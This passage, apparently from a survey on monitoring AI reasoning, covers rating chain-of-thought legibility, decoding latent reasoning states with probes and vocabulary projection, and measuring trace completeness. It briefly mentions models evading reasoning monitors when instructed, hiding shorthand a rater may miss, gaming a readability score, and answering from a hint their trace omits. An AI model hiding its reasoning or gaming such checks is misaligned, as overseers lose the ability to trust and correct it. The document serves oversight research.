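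Emmons and colleagues describe the two raters' results as similar, and both raters rank the models in the same order for readability. The shortfall from a perfect score varies more between raters. If every imperfect trace lost exactly one point, R1's scores would mean about 3 imperfect traces in 100 with Pro as rater and 9 with Flash, while Qwen3's would mean about 11 and 26. Swapping one Gemini model for another is also only a weak test of favouritism, since models from the same developer may share habits.

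### Why another study found R1 illegible

In the same month, Jose (2025) reported nearly the opposite about R1 in *Reasoning Models Sometimes Output Illegible Chains of Thought*. He rated traces from 14 models and found that R1, R1-Zero and QwQ often produced nonsensical phrases, random words and non-English characters before returning to coherent text in their final answers. Claude models' traces were more readable. Larger models tended to be less readable than smaller ones trained the same way, and traces were less readable on harder questions.

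The details of the R1 test come from a researcher who writes as nostalgebraist and re-ran it in *R1 CoT illegibility revisited*.

| | Emmons and colleagues | Jose's test of R1 |
|---|---|---|
| Questions | Four hard benchmarks | 100 GPQA Diamond questions, without the answer choices |
| Traces rated | Only those that led to correct answers | All, three per question |
| Rater | Gemini 2.5 Pro | GPT-4o |
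| Scale | 0 to 4, where 4 is best | Higher is worse |
| Result for R1 | 99.2% readable | Average illegibility of 4.30 |

In Jose's data, 60 of the roughly 300 traces scored 7 or more for illegibility. Emmons and colleagues would have discarded 42 of those 60 because they led to wrong answers. But the other 18 still make up about a tenth of the traces that GPT-4o graded as correct or partly correct. If R1 had behaved that way in Emmons and colleagues' tests, it could hardly have averaged 99%.

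Removing the answer choices also made Jose's questions harder, and his rubric was stricter on difficult material. GPT-4o marked one trace down partly because its chemical notation "may confuse readers unfamiliar with SMILES", a standard way of writing molecules as text strings. Jose later reported feedback that the rater inflated some scores for reasoning that was legible but hard to follow.

The largest cause was the host running the model, not either rubric. R1 is an open model, so many companies run their own copies of it, and nostalgebraist suspected that some had set it up badly. Jose's traces came from a host called Targon. With the same questions, rubric and rater but a different host, Novita, the average illegibility fell from 4.30 to 2.28 and no trace scored above 5. The Novita copy also gave fewer wrong answers, 29% against 40%, which suggests that the Targon copy was the faulty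 one.

Jose accepted that his results were "contaminated by bad inference setups" and that the paper lacked good evidence for some of its claims. He thought the results for Qwen models were probably less sensitive to the host, but wasn't confident. The R1 finding therefore shouldn't count against Emmons and colleagues' score, but the QwQ finding is still unresolved. A later post, *What counts as illegible reasoning?*, also describes difficulty reproducing illegible reasoning in open models and the limits of model raters in detecting it.

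### Whether the illegible parts help the answer

An unreadable passage is more worrying if the model uses it. Jose tested whether the model does by cutting traces off at a legibility threshold and having it answer from what was left. Accuracy fell by 53%, and he concluded that the illegible portions contributed to performance. But cutting a trace short removes everything after the cut, including any readable steps, so we can't conclude from the drop that the illegible text itself improved accuracy.

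In another test, Jose generated 100 answers to each of 100 questions and compared the readable traces with the unreadable ones. Overall, readability had very little correlation with correctness, although on many individual questions the more readable traces were correct either more often or less often than the others.

The re-run gives some evidence that illegible text hurt accuracy. On the questions where Targon's traces averaged 7 or more for illegibility, 78% of its answers were wrong, compared with 48% of Novita's. Jose replied that illegible reasoning could still help a model while being worse than the readable reasoning it might have used instead. Both could be true, and comparing two hosts can't distinguish them.

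*Exploring Reinforcement Learning Effects on Chain-of-Thought Legibility*, a project from an autumn 2025 research mentorship programme, made small models produce gibberish. The researchers trained a 1.5-billion-parameter version of R1 on grade-school word problems, with settings that encouraged unlikely word choices. Accuracy held steady or improved as nonsense tokens spread through the traces.

In one problem, a girl wants an $800 phone, can trade in her old one for $240 and earns $80 a week. The trace contains the correct calculations, 800 − 240 = 560 and 560 / 80 = 7, with strings of code and unrelated scripts between them. In almost every example the researchers examined, the model seemed to ignore the gibberish, and the reasoning it needed was still in plain language. Rewarding short traces also failed to induce useful but unreadable shorthand. The models were very small and their training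 was deliberately unusual, so larger models could behave differently.

On Emmons and colleagues' scales, the phone trace would probably get a low readability score and a high coverage score. A readability score alone can't distinguish a trace with junk between its steps from one whose reasoning is itself in code. A high score also doesn't show which steps mattered, as with the two equally clear checks in the geometry solution.

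### Experts, foreign languages and capable raters

The rubric is unclear about how to score a research-level proof written in fluent English. Emmons and colleagues define the reader by language ability, which suggests a score of 4. But the rater's prompt also says that a "typical, unaided human" must be able to follow the trace, which suggests a much lower score. A mathematician who asked the question could easily follow the proof, but the rater has to guess who asked it. Anyone who uses the rubric on specialist material should state the reader's expertise in the prompt.

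Emmons and colleagues say a monitor should flag an unexpected switch of language, though they concede that this rule may fail on tasks such as translation. The rule is clear but harsh, since it gives a fluent German trace for an English question the same readability score as random characters. Readers therefore can't tell from an average score which occurred.

Readability is hardest to rate when the rater understands more than people do. The rater marked down Base64 and ROT13, perhaps because both are obviously codes. A private shorthand made of English words would be harder to catch, since the rater might fill in the gaps without noticing that a person couldn't. Emmons and colleagues acknowledge that the rater's abilities determine which steps a trace can skip and still get full coverage. Upgrading the rater could therefore raise scores with no change in the traces, so developers should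 re-rate a fixed set of old traces whenever the rater changes.

Human ratings would help calibrate the rater, but people disagree too. *Articulation Upper Bounds for Language Models* (2026) describes a study in which seven people rated the readability of 30 passages. The median kappa between pairs of raters was 0.50, which is only moderate agreement. Because the human readers disagreed with each other, no rater could match all of them.

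Rubrics also differ in what they count as illegible. *CLORE* (Wu, Xue and colleagues, 2026) puts illegible text and text irrelevant to the task in one category, although an irrelevant sentence can be clear. The project on gibberish in small models used a scale from 0 to 100 that took verbosity into account, whereas Emmons and colleagues deliberately ignore verbosity. Scores from different rubrics are therefore not comparable, even when the rubrics use the word "legibility".

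Roytburg, Sridhar and Ippolito (2026), in *Measuring Weak-to-Strong Legibility of Reasoning Models*, replaced the rater's opinion with a practical test. They gave a small model the problem and the first $x$ percent of another model's trace, let it finish, and checked the answer. If $\mu_T(x)$ is the small models' average accuracy after they have seen $x$ percent of the traces from model $T$, and $X$ is the set of percentages tested, then

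$$\text{transfer utility}(T) = \frac{1}{|X|} \sum_{x \in X} \mu_T(x)$$

A high value means that small models could use the trace from early on. A trace that states the answer in its first line could get a high value, so a second score measures how evenly the small models' successes are spread along the trace.

Among 12 open models, GPT-OSS 120B was the most accurate but ranked tenth on transfer utility. Emmons and colleagues' rater had scored the same model above 99% for readability. Its traces may be clear to a strong reader but too terse for a weak one. Capable models don't have to be terse, though, since Kimi K2 Thinking ranked first on transfer utility and third on accuracy. Transfer utility mixes readability with completeness, because a small model can fail either when it misunderstands a step or when the step is missing.

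### Ratings of newer models

The five models in Emmons and colleagues' table date from 2025, so their scores don't describe current systems. Roytburg and colleagues included more recent open models but left out closed ones because their providers share only summaries of the reasoning. For closed models, outsiders have to rely on what the developers report.

In its June 2026 system card for Claude Mythos 5, a report on the model's abilities and safety tests, Anthropic described the model's reasoning text as "somewhat denser and more difficult to interpret" than that of earlier models. OpenAI reported that it had seen no evidence of GPT-6 Astra hiding reasoning inside ordinary text, but that models of this class could evade its monitors when instructed to. Neither statement is a rating on a published scale, so neither shows how far these models have moved from the 2025 scores.

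Training may be one cause of such changes. *Balancing Faithfulness and Performance in Reasoning via Multi-Listener Soft Execution* (2026) reused Emmons and colleagues' rubric with GPT-OSS 20B as the rater. Compared with the original model, training for correct answers alone lowered readability by 2.1 points, while training for faithfulness alone raised it by 1.5. The effects are small, but they suggest that readability may change when a developer rewards only correct answers. Emmons and colleagues advise against training on the readability score itself, because a model could learn to raise its score without becoming easier to understand.

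### Why a rubric cannot score a vector

Every level of the readability scale describes text. A rater given the 4,608 numbers in a six-vector latent trace from GPT-2 Small would have to score it 0, whatever the numbers encoded. Every latent trace would get the same score, so the scale cannot distinguish between them.

A researcher can instead decode the vectors and rate the resulting text, but the rating then describes the decoder's output. The vocabulary projection for Carmen's problem would get a low score, while an auxiliary decoder like SIM-CoT's could produce neat lines of arithmetic and get a 4. It might do so even for a vector that contained nothing useful, because all its training examples were equations. A fair report of a latent trace's readability would name the decoder and give the same decoder's score on random vectors.

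## Reading continuous states with a decoder

Decoder accuracy is the share of latent states for which a decoder's output matches what a researcher expected to find there. The number depends on four choices:

- The states: which vectors the researcher collected, from which layer and position, and on which problems.
- The target: what counts as a correct output. It may be a gold step (a step from the dataset's own written solution), a label such as "the prompt contained a hint", or a whole passage of text.
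- The decoder class: vocabulary projection needs no training, while a linear probe learns a set of weights for the numbers in the vector. A decoder can also be a small neural network or a complete language model.
- The score: one researcher may count how often the target is among the ten best-matching tokens, and another how often a classifier picks the right label.

Decoders differ in what they are trained to produce. SIM-CoT's auxiliary decoder has to generate a whole equation from one vector. Chang and colleagues instead used 1,000 problems from the GSM8K training set to train a linear map between latent states and the hidden states of the matching written steps. A close match would show that a simple transformation relates the two kinds of state. But the map outputs another vector, which a person can't read.

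### Why the score belongs to the state and the decoder together

In Carmen's problem, vocabulary projection found 5 and 8 near $z_4$ and 40 near $z_5$. If a researcher trained a large neural network to output 40 from $z_4$ alone, the network could succeed by learning to multiply. The researcher might then wrongly conclude that the model had already computed 40 at $z_4$. A weak decoder causes the opposite mistake. If a state holds a long number such as 48,275, vocabulary projection has no single token for it, and the researcher might conclude that the state is empty.

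In *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, Hewitt and Liang (2019) pointed out that if a set of vectors preserves everything in the input, a powerful enough probe with enough training data can learn any task from those vectors. Earlier researchers had compared probes to thermometers, but Hewitt and Liang compared them to craftspeople, whose results depend on skill as well as materials.

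### Control tasks and selectivity

Their remedy was to train the same kind of probe on a second task that it could only learn by memorising. The vectors came from ELMo, a 2018 language model that gives each word a vector reflecting its sentence. The real task was to label each word with one of 45 parts of speech. For the control task, Hewitt and Liang gave each word in the vocabulary a random label and kept that label wherever the word appeared. Since the labels are arbitrary, a probe can only get them right by recognising the word and remembering its label. The difference between the two scores is the probe's selectivity:

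$$\text{selectivity} = \text{accuracy on the real task} - \text{accuracy on the control task}$$

| Probe | Real task (%) | Control task (%) | Selectivity (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2 | 71.2 | 26.0 |
| Neural network, 1,000 hidden units | 97.3 | 92.8 | 4.5 |
| Neural network, 10 hidden units | 97.2 | 80.6 | 16.6 |

The three probes score about the same on the real task. The control task shows that the large network could have reached its 97.3% mostly by memorising words, so that score is weaker evidence about the vectors than the linear probe's 97.2%. Dropout, which switches off random parts of a probe during training and was then the most popular way to constrain one, did not reliably help.

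Selectivity also ranked ELMo's layers differently than accuracy did. The linear probe's part-of-speech accuracy was 97.2% on the first layer and 96.6% on the second, but its selectivity was 26.0 on the first and 31.4 on the second. Hewitt and Liang suggest that the first layer's higher accuracy may come from word identities being easier to read there. Comparing early and late latent states by decoder accuracy alone could therefore be misleading about which states better represent a property.

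Always choosing the simplest probe isn't a solution either. On a harder task, identifying which word each word depends on grammatically, a simple probe reached 89.0% accuracy and a deeper network 93.9%. Hewitt and Liang concluded that the vectors contained some information about sentence structure that the simple probe couldn't extract.

Other researchers have criticised how control tasks are built. *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) points out that "love" can be a noun or a verb in English but has only one label in the control task, so the best strategy there is pure memorisation, unlike in the real task. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) describes a probe that scored 74.48% on a control task. Its selectivity score would have made it the worst in the comparison, yet the researchers' other tests had ranked it the most selective. They questioned the assumption that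 success on random labels can only come from the probe.

*Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length* (2020) proposes an alternative that needs less tuning. The method measures how many bits are needed to transmit the labels to someone who already has the vectors. It penalises the complexity of a probe that memorises, because such a probe needs a long description.

A probe of a reasoning trace can rely on position, much as a probe of ELMo could rely on word identity. If the second latent state usually holds the result of the first step, a probe could predict its contents just by recognising that it is the second. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) deals with this problem in written traces. Its probes predict whether copying a hidden state from a written chain into another run will recover the answer. States from early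 in the chain recover it more often.

One control gives every state at a position the same random label, so a probe can succeed only by identifying the state's position. Another shuffles the real labels among the states at each position. All 50 probes at the layers in the main analysis had a higher AUROC (where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect) on the real labels than on the shuffled ones, by an average of 0.284 on an eight-billion-parameter model and 0.263 on a seven-billion-parameter one. The probes had therefore detected something besides position. The same controls would suit latent traces, where every problem gets the same number of states.

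### Usable information

Control tasks measure how much a probe can do by itself. Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2020), in *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints*, instead defined information relative to the reader. Their example is a set of encrypted messages intercepted from an opponent. In standard information theory, the messages contain a lot of information about the opponent's plans because someone with unlimited computing power could decrypt them, but they contain almost no usable information for a reader with ordinary computing resources.

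Let $Z$ be a latent state, $Y$ the target, and $\mathcal{V}$ a family of readers, such as all linear probes. Each reader $f$ takes a state and returns a probability for every possible value of $Y$. The uncertainty that remains after the best reader in the family has seen the state is

$$H_{\mathcal{V}}(Y \mid Z) = \inf_{f \in \mathcal{V}} \mathbb{E}\left[-\log_2 f[Z](Y)\right]$$

where "inf" means the lowest value that readers in the family can reach or approach. Usable information is the amount by which the state reduces that family's uncertainty:

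$$I_{\mathcal{V}}(Z \to Y) = H_{\mathcal{V}}(Y) - H_{\mathcal{V}}(Y \mid Z)$$

Here $H_{\mathcal{V}}(Y)$ is the best reader's uncertainty about $Y$ when it does not see the state. Xu and colleagues require every family to include readers that ignore the state, so usable information is never negative. If the family contains every possible reader, usable information equals mutual information.

Suppose the target is whether Carmen's total time is an even or odd number of minutes, and a latent state holds only two numbers. The first, $a$, is +1 if her crossword time is even and −1 if it is odd. The second, $b$, encodes her sudoku time in the same way. All four combinations are equally likely, so without the state, a reader has 1 bit of uncertainty about the target.

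The total is even when $a$ and $b$ are equal, so that their product $ab$ is +1. A linear reader can only compute a weighted sum of $a$ and $b$, and since neither number is informative alone, no choice of weights beats guessing. A reader that can multiply them gets the answer every time. If the model runs one more layer, which writes $ab$ into the state as a third number, the linear reader can get the answer too.

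| Reader | State holds $a$ and $b$ | State also holds $ab$ |
|---|---|---|
| Linear | 0 bits | 1 bit |
| Can multiply | 1 bit | 1 bit |

Less clear-cut cases fall in between. If the best reader in a family gives the correct answer a probability of 0.9 every time, its remaining uncertainty is $-\log_2 0.9$, or about 0.15 bits, so the state holds about 0.85 bits of usable information for that family.

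In standard information theory, processing a signal can't add information to it. But the extra layer raised the linear reader's usable information from zero to one bit, much as decrypting a message makes it informative to someone without the key. Comparing the rows helps show where the model does its computation. When a powerful reader gets a bit from a state and a linear reader gets none, the model may have the inputs but not have combined them yet, or it may have combined them and stored the result in a form that a linear reader can't use. *Bridging Functional and Representational Similarity via Usable Information* (2026) describes the second case, in which a state contains much total information but little usable information.

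Mutual information is hard to estimate for vectors as long as GPT-2 Small's 768-number states. Xu and colleagues proved that usable information can be estimated from examples with a bounded error. The bound shrinks as the number of examples grows and is larger for more complex families of readers. A conditional version measures what the state adds to information the reader already has. For latent traces, that information should be the prompt, since a decoder that can see Carmen's question could work out the answer without any latent state.

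### Whether the model needs its latent states

Dilgren and Wiegreffe applied the simplest decoder, vocabulary projection, to latent traces on a large scale. They first checked, without using a decoder, that the models needed their latent states, since a decoded state reveals little about the reasoning if the model reaches the same answer without that state.

Dilgren and Wiegreffe trained versions of GPT-2 Small and Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct to reason with Coconut or CODI, to write out steps, or to answer immediately. For CODI on GPT-2 Small for arithmetic, they used Shen and colleagues' published model instead. The latent models always used six latent states. Besides GSM8k-Aug, they used two sets of logic puzzles about invented categories, PrOntoQA and ProsQA. A typical PrOntoQA problem lists rules such as "Each vumpus is a brimpus", states that Max is a vumpus, and asks whether it is true or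 false that Max is not wooden. ProsQA is similar but generally has more chains of rules that don't lead to the answer.

In the early-stopping test, Dilgren and Wiegreffe inserted the end-of-thought marker after zero to five latent states and compared the answer with the one the model gave after all six. When a model wrote its reasoning as text, they removed complete steps instead. The table gives the average share of the trace a model needed before its answer stopped changing.

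| Base model | Dataset | Written steps | Coconut | CODI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Small | GSM8k-Aug | 99.3% | 69.0% | 53.6% |
| GPT-2 Small | ProsQA | 97.7% | 0.0% | 4.0% |
| GPT-2 Small | PrOntoQA | 47.1% | 0.1% | 0.5% |
| Llama-3.2-1B | GSM8k-Aug | 90.6% | 22.5% | 37.7% |
| Llama-3.2-1B | ProsQA | 74.7% | 0.0% | 0.7% |
| Llama-3.2-1B | PrOntoQA | 54.7% | 0.0% | 0.7% |

On the logic puzzles, the latent models almost always reached their final answer with no latent states. On arithmetic they used some of the states, about four of the six for Coconut on GPT-2, although the number varied widely between problems.

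These results are surprising because latent models had done well on ProsQA. Coconut on GPT-2 answered 98.0% of ProsQA problems correctly, compared with 74.2% for the model that wrote out steps and 76.0% for the one that answered immediately. Hao and colleagues attributed this kind of advantage to searching several paths at once in the latent states. But latent models are also trained on written solutions, unlike the immediate-answer model.

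To separate the two explanations, Dilgren and Wiegreffe trained models that could each answer in all three modes. The Coconut version on GPT-2 scored 94.2% on ProsQA both with and without latent states, and 88.2% with written steps. Coconut's advantage over answering immediately therefore seems to come from training.

PrOntoQA also has a shortcut that lets a model solve every problem without any logic. Dilgren and Wiegreffe noticed that the model can follow the rules from category to category, always choosing the next category that itself belongs to the most others, which amounts to counting how often names appear in the prompt.

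The three-mode models also complicate the arithmetic result. On GSM8k-Aug, the Coconut version on GPT-2 scored 22.1% with latent states, 22.4% without them and 41.3% with written steps, while CODI on GPT-2 gained about six points from its latent states. Dependence on latent states therefore varies with the training recipe. This doesn't contradict the early-stopping result for the separately trained models, because training one model in three modes may change how it uses latent states. Dilgren and Wiegreffe limited their decoding experiments to GSM8k-Aug and advised researchers to check that latent states matter on a dataset before interpreting them.

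### Searching for the written solution

A person can compare the tokens for Carmen's problem with the known solution by eye. Dilgren and Wiegreffe automated the comparison with what they call a backtracking search:

1. List the ten best-matching tokens for each latent state and at the answer position.
2. Check that the correct answer is among the tokens at the answer position. When the model answered correctly, this is always true.
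3. Look for the numbers that the last written step combines, at earlier positions than its result.
4. If one of those numbers is itself the result of a step, look for that step's numbers earlier still, and continue back to the start of the solution.

The search ignores plus and multiplication signs, because latent states rarely match them. If a number takes several tokens, the search accepts the first non-zero token, so 5 counts as a match for 0.5. Since most problems have several valid solutions, Dilgren and Wiegreffe also searched for alternatives, with a median of five per problem.

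For Coconut on GPT-2, the search found the dataset's solution in 54% of correctly answered problems, and some valid solution in 65%. When the search could take starting numbers from the question as well as from the latent states, the rate rose to 93%.

The other three models (Coconut on Llama and both CODI models) mostly encoded intermediate results, not the numbers used to compute them. The search found a solution in 65 to 71% of their correct answers when it could use numbers from the question, and in 8 to 17% when it couldn't. The full paper gives the range across all four models as 65 to 93%, but the abstract of the ICLR version by Dilgren and Wiegreffe gives it as 71 to 93%.

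The allowance for question numbers makes the test much easier. In a two-step problem such as 5 × 8 = 40 followed by 100 − 40 = 60, the 5, 8 and 100 are all in the question, and a model that answers correctly has already produced the 60. The search only has to find 40 among the top ten tokens of any of six latent states. The higher rates are therefore evidence that intermediate results are present, but weak evidence that the latent trace contains a whole solution. Longer problems are a stricter test. Between two-step and five-step problems, the rate fell from 99% to 38% for Coconut on GPT-2 and from 85% to 20% for CODI on GPT-2.

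As a control, Dilgren and Wiegreffe searched each problem for solutions taken from other problems. They found even the best of five random solutions in only 2 to 8% of cases, so ten tokens per state are not enough to match just any solution. But a solution to another problem usually contains different numbers, which makes it easy to reject. A harder baseline would use wrong solutions built from the same question's numbers, such as 10 × 8 = 80 for Carmen.

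On wrongly answered problems, the search still found a valid solution 24 to 36% of the time when it could also use numbers from the question. One such problem asks how much money Bailey started with if she receives $5 a week for 8 weeks and ends up with $100. The tokens decoded from Coconut included everything needed for the right answer, 60, but 140 matched more strongly, as if the model had added the $40 she received instead of subtracting it. When a decoder returns only a list of likely tokens, the list can contain a correct solution that the model didn't follow.

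The search also misses some solutions that are present. In a problem about three people's crabs, the model appeared to add three numbers in one step, while the dataset's solution used two steps, so no listed solution matched. In another problem, the model probably represented 30% as 30, while the written solution had 30/100. Dilgren and Wiegreffe therefore describe their rates as a lower bound on interpretability. That is reasonable for such misses, but the loose matching of multi-token numbers and the use of numbers borrowed from the question could also produce false matches.

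### Reconstructing a trace without the solution

The backtracking search needs a known solution, which a person monitoring a model wouldn't have. Dilgren and Wiegreffe's second method, forward chaining, builds a trace from the latent states and then tests it with altered prompts.

One of their examples is a problem that CODI on Llama answered correctly. Ali has won 22 medals for counting, Izzy has 5 fewer, and together they have a tenth of the medals the organisers have given out. The question is how many medals the organisers have given out. The method takes the highest-ranked whole number for each latent state as the result of a step. For the third latent state this is 17, which can be calculated from the available numbers as either 22 − 5 or 5 + 22 − 10. To choose between the two calculations, the method changes one number in the prompt at a time and checks whether the decoded result changes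 as each calculation predicts.

| Change to the prompt | Decoded result | Predicted by 22 − 5 | Predicted by 5 + 22 − 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 22 becomes 23 | 18 | 18 | 18 |
| 5 becomes 6 | 16 | 16 | 18 |
| 10 becomes 20 | 17 | not tested | 7 |
| 22 becomes 21 | 16 | 16 | not tested |

The correct explanation passed all three of its tests, and the wrong one passed only one. The method then confirmed 22 + 17 = 39 and 39 × 10 = 390 in the same way and joined the steps into a complete trace.

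The experiment covered only the 460 of 1,319 test problems in which every number was unique and took a single token, because the method uses vocabulary projection and has to tell numbers apart. For Coconut on GPT-2, the method found a fully verified trace for 93% of correct answers when each step had to pass at least one of three tests, 84% when it had to pass two, and 67% when it had to pass all three. The one-test standard is lenient, since the wrong explanation of Izzy's medals would also have met it. Requiring all three is strict, because a model may miscalculate or change its approach when a number in the prompt changes. In the medal problem, the last step passed only two of its three tests.

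A decoded number that changes as predicted when the prompt changes is better evidence than a matching token, because a coincidental match would be unlikely to change in the right way. But it doesn't show that the answer depends on that latent state. An experimenter has to intervene on the state to show that.

Rates for other models were lower. Moving Coconut from GPT-2 to Llama reduced the share of verified traces by up to 49 percentage points, while CODI's rate changed by at most eight. For Coconut on GPT-2, the rate was up to 62 points lower on wrong answers than on correct ones. Dilgren and Wiegreffe point out that a failed search can therefore be a sign that the answer is wrong. However, this also means the decoder is less likely to produce a trace for wrong answers, where people most need one to find the error.

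### Whether training on written steps explains the success

Two other experiments bear on Dilgren and Wiegreffe's caution that their results may be an artefact of training on written solutions.

Aswal, Ferraz and colleagues (2026), in *Observable Patterns Are Not Explanations*, compared Coconut and CODI on GPT-2 Small with control models. One control had the same staged training as Coconut, but received a fixed set of learned "pause" tokens at the thought positions instead of its own vectors. They applied vocabulary projection to these positions and counted how often the decoded tokens matched an intermediate result from the written solution. The pause-token model had a higher match rate than CODI, although its arithmetic accuracy was lower (26.4% compared with 41.8%). Ordinary GPT-2, without training on the task, had a match rate near zero.

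Decodable intermediate results therefore don't show that a model reasons by passing vectors forward, since a model that never does so has them too. The result is consistent with the intermediate numbers coming from training on written steps. For every model, the match between the order of the states and the order of the written steps also weakened sharply along the trace, which counts against reading the states as an orderly list of steps. Aswal and colleagues also intervened on the thought positions to see whether they affected the answer. Running forward chaining on the pause-token model would separately test whether its numbers change correctly with the prompt.

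Geiping and colleagues' recurrent-depth model, Huginn-3.5B, learned to loop during general pretraining on text, not from step-by-step solutions. In *Latent Chain-of-Thought?*, Lu, Yang and colleagues (2025) gave it short arithmetic problems such as (9 + 8) × 2 and prompted it to give only the answer. The model ran its four recurrent blocks of layers 16 times, and Lu and colleagues decoded the hidden state after every block separately with vocabulary projection and a "coda lens". The coda lens first passes the state through the two blocks that the model normally uses to turn its last recurrent state into a prediction.

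The two decoders gave opposite results for the same states. After the fourth block, vocabulary projection returned words such as "unity" and "friendships", while the coda lens returned 6, 5, 1, 7 and 2. After the first block, vocabulary projection mostly returned numbers, while the coda lens returned "answer" and "clarification". A researcher using only one decoder would have called half of these states meaningless, and which half would have depended on the decoder.

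Lu and colleagues then looked for signs of step-by-step reasoning, using the best block for each decoder and 67 problems that the model had answered correctly. In 2 × 3 + 1, a model that works step by step should favour 6 early and 7 later. Instead, the intermediate result and the final answer both rose quickly through the rankings in the first few loops, with the final answer generally ahead. In most examples the order briefly reversed around the sixth loop, which Lu and colleagues left for future work.

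They found little evidence of step-by-step latent reasoning in Huginn, but didn't rule it out. This is consistent with Dilgren and Wiegreffe's caveat, but Huginn also differs from Coconut in design, and there may have been little reasoning to find, since it got only 19% of these simple sums right. On GSM8K, it scored less than 5% without written steps, however many loops it ran, and 24.87% with them under the stricter of two scoring rules.

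### Decoders that write free text

When vocabulary projection finds no informative word, it returns one like "whereas", which at least looks odd, but a language model used as a decoder always returns fluent text. *Faithful Activation Verbalization* (2026) gives the example of a hidden state taken from a sentence about the 2002 Directors Guild of America Awards, which Carl Reiner hosted. A decoder might produce a vague statement that an award ceremony took place, or a confident sentence with the wrong date or host. In the second case, a reader cannot tell from the text which details came from the state.

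Such a decoder can also answer correctly for the wrong reasons, and *Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?* (2025) describes two ways this happens. Hidden states contain much of the model's input text, so the decoder may recover the input and answer from that. The decoder is also a language model with its own knowledge, so it may answer a factual question without using the other model's state. The researchers tested for this by training the model under study on new facts that the decoder could not know. They concluded that decoders may fail to answer correctly unless the input text alone is enough.

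A different test gave a more favourable result. *Selecting The Most Informative Tokens in Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) describes decoders applied to fine-tuned copies of a model, each of which had learned to hint at a secret word without stating it. The researchers gave three copies the same text and used the same decoder on all of them. The decoder produced three different readings, so it could not have been just reconstructing the text, and the differences must have come from the states.

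Both problems could affect latent traces. SIM-CoT's auxiliary decoder can't copy Carmen's numbers from the prompt, which it never sees, but it could still write a plausible equation for a vector that contains nothing. Its output is also harder to check. With ordinary hidden states, a researcher can compare the output with the text the model was processing. A latent state has no text at its position, so the researcher can only compare the output with a written solution that the model may not have followed.

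Baselines can show how much of a free-text decoder's output depends on the state. A researcher can run the decoder on random vectors, on latent states from other problems and, if it normally sees the prompt, on the prompt alone. Suppose it writes the correct step for 70% of latent states, and still does so 45% of the time when each state is replaced with one from a different problem. A decoder could then get at least 45 of the 70 points by learning which steps are common in grade-school arithmetic, and only the remaining 25 are evidence that its output depends on the state.

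## Completeness of a trace

A decoder may find the number 40 in a latent state, but that doesn't show whether the trace holds everything the answer depended on. Researchers can test for missing content without turning the trace into words. They measure how well someone could predict the model's answer from the trace alone, and how much adding the prompt would improve the prediction.

### Sufficiency and completeness in bits

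Entropy measures uncertainty about an outcome. If the possible answers $a$ have probabilities $p(a)$, then

$$H(A) = -\sum_a p(a) \log_2 p(a)$$

Suppose a model is answering a question with four options, and a reader has no idea which one it will pick. The reader gives each option a probability of 0.25, so the entropy is 2 bits. After seeing the trace, the reader gives one option 0.97 and the others 0.01 each. The likely option now contributes about 0.04 bits and the other three about 0.20 together, so the entropy falls to about 0.24 bits.

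Jia and colleagues call a trace sufficient when little uncertainty about the model's answer remains given the trace. They write this uncertainty as $H(A \mid C)$ and average it over traces. The answer doesn't have to be correct, so a trace that leads clearly to a wrong option is sufficient if the model then gives that option.

For completeness, they compare this reader with one who also has the prompt:

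$$I(P; A \mid C) = H(A \mid C) - H(A \mid P, C)$$

The left side is the conditional mutual information. A trace is complete when this quantity is close to zero, and it is exactly zero when $p(A \mid P, C) = p(A \mid C)$, the condition given earlier.

In the invented case where Carmen's tutor suggests 75, suppose the remark appears in half of the prompts, the model answers 75 whenever it appears and 70 otherwise, and the trace contains the same three lines of arithmetic either way. To a reader who knows this but sees only the trace, 70 and 75 are equally likely, so $H(A \mid C)$ is 1 bit. A reader who also sees the prompt knows the answer, so $H(A \mid P, C)$ is 0 and the trace leaves 1 bit unexplained.

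If the remark appeared in only one prompt in a hundred, the same calculation would give about 0.08 bits. The trace would be just as silent about the hint, but the average would look almost complete. The individual prompts reveal the problem, because the conditional mutual information is also an average of gaps between two predictions:

$$I(P; A \mid C) = \mathbb{E}\left[ D_{\text{KL}}\big( p(A \mid P, C) \,\|\, p(A \mid C) \big) \right]$$

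Here $D_{\text{KL}}(p \,\|\, q) = \sum_a p(a) \log_2 \frac{p(a)}{q(a)}$ is the KL divergence, which measures how far the distribution $q$ is from $p$. In the one-in-a-hundred case, the gap is about 6.6 bits on the prompts with the remark and 0.01 bits on the rest. A search for rare misbehaviour should therefore examine the largest gaps as well as the average.

### How Jia and colleagues estimate them

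An exact calculation would need every prompt that could have led to a given trace, so Jia and colleagues use approximations. The "DE" in the approximations' names stands for direct effect, the prompt's influence on the answer that bypasses the trace. Jia and colleagues call causal relevance "necessity."

| Property | Score | What it measures | Better when |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sufficiency | Answer entropy | $H_q(A \mid C)$, where $q$ is a separate reference model | Lower |
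| Completeness | KL-DE | Change in the answer when the model can't attend to the prompt | Lower |
| Completeness | Grad-DE | Prompt's share of the answer's sensitivity | Lower |
| Necessity | KL-Nec | Change in the answer when the model can't attend to the trace | Higher |
| Necessity | Grad-Nec | Trace's share of the answer's sensitivity | Higher |

Answer entropy measures only how confident the reference model is. A reference model that confidently predicts the wrong answer gets the same low score as one that correctly predicts the answer given by the model that produced the trace.

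For the KL scores, the researchers run the model on the whole sequence of prompt, trace and answer to get $p(A \mid P, C)$. They then run it again with attention from the answer tokens to the prompt tokens blocked, which approximates $p(A \mid C)$. KL-DE is the KL divergence between these two distributions. Blocking attention from the answer to the trace instead approximates $p(A \mid P)$, and KL-Nec is the divergence between that distribution and $p(A \mid P, C)$.

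This mask blocks only the direct path from prompt to answer. The trace tokens can still attend to the prompt, so their hidden states may carry information about it that is missing from the text, and the answer tokens can use that information. A low KL-DE therefore suggests that the prompt influenced the answer through the trace positions, but not that a person could find that influence in the text.

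The gradient scores need no blocking. Let $\mathcal{L}_A$ be the model's error on the answer tokens and $\mathbf{e}_t$ the embedding of token $t$. The sensitivity to that token is $g_t = \|\partial \mathcal{L}_A / \partial \mathbf{e}_t\|_2$, roughly how much the error would change if someone nudged the embedding. Let $G_P$, $G_C$ and $G_A$ be the totals of these sensitivities over the prompt, the trace and the answer. Then

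$$\text{Grad-DE} = \frac{G_P}{G_P + G_C + G_A}, \qquad \text{Grad-Nec} = \frac{G_C}{G_P + G_C + G_A}$$

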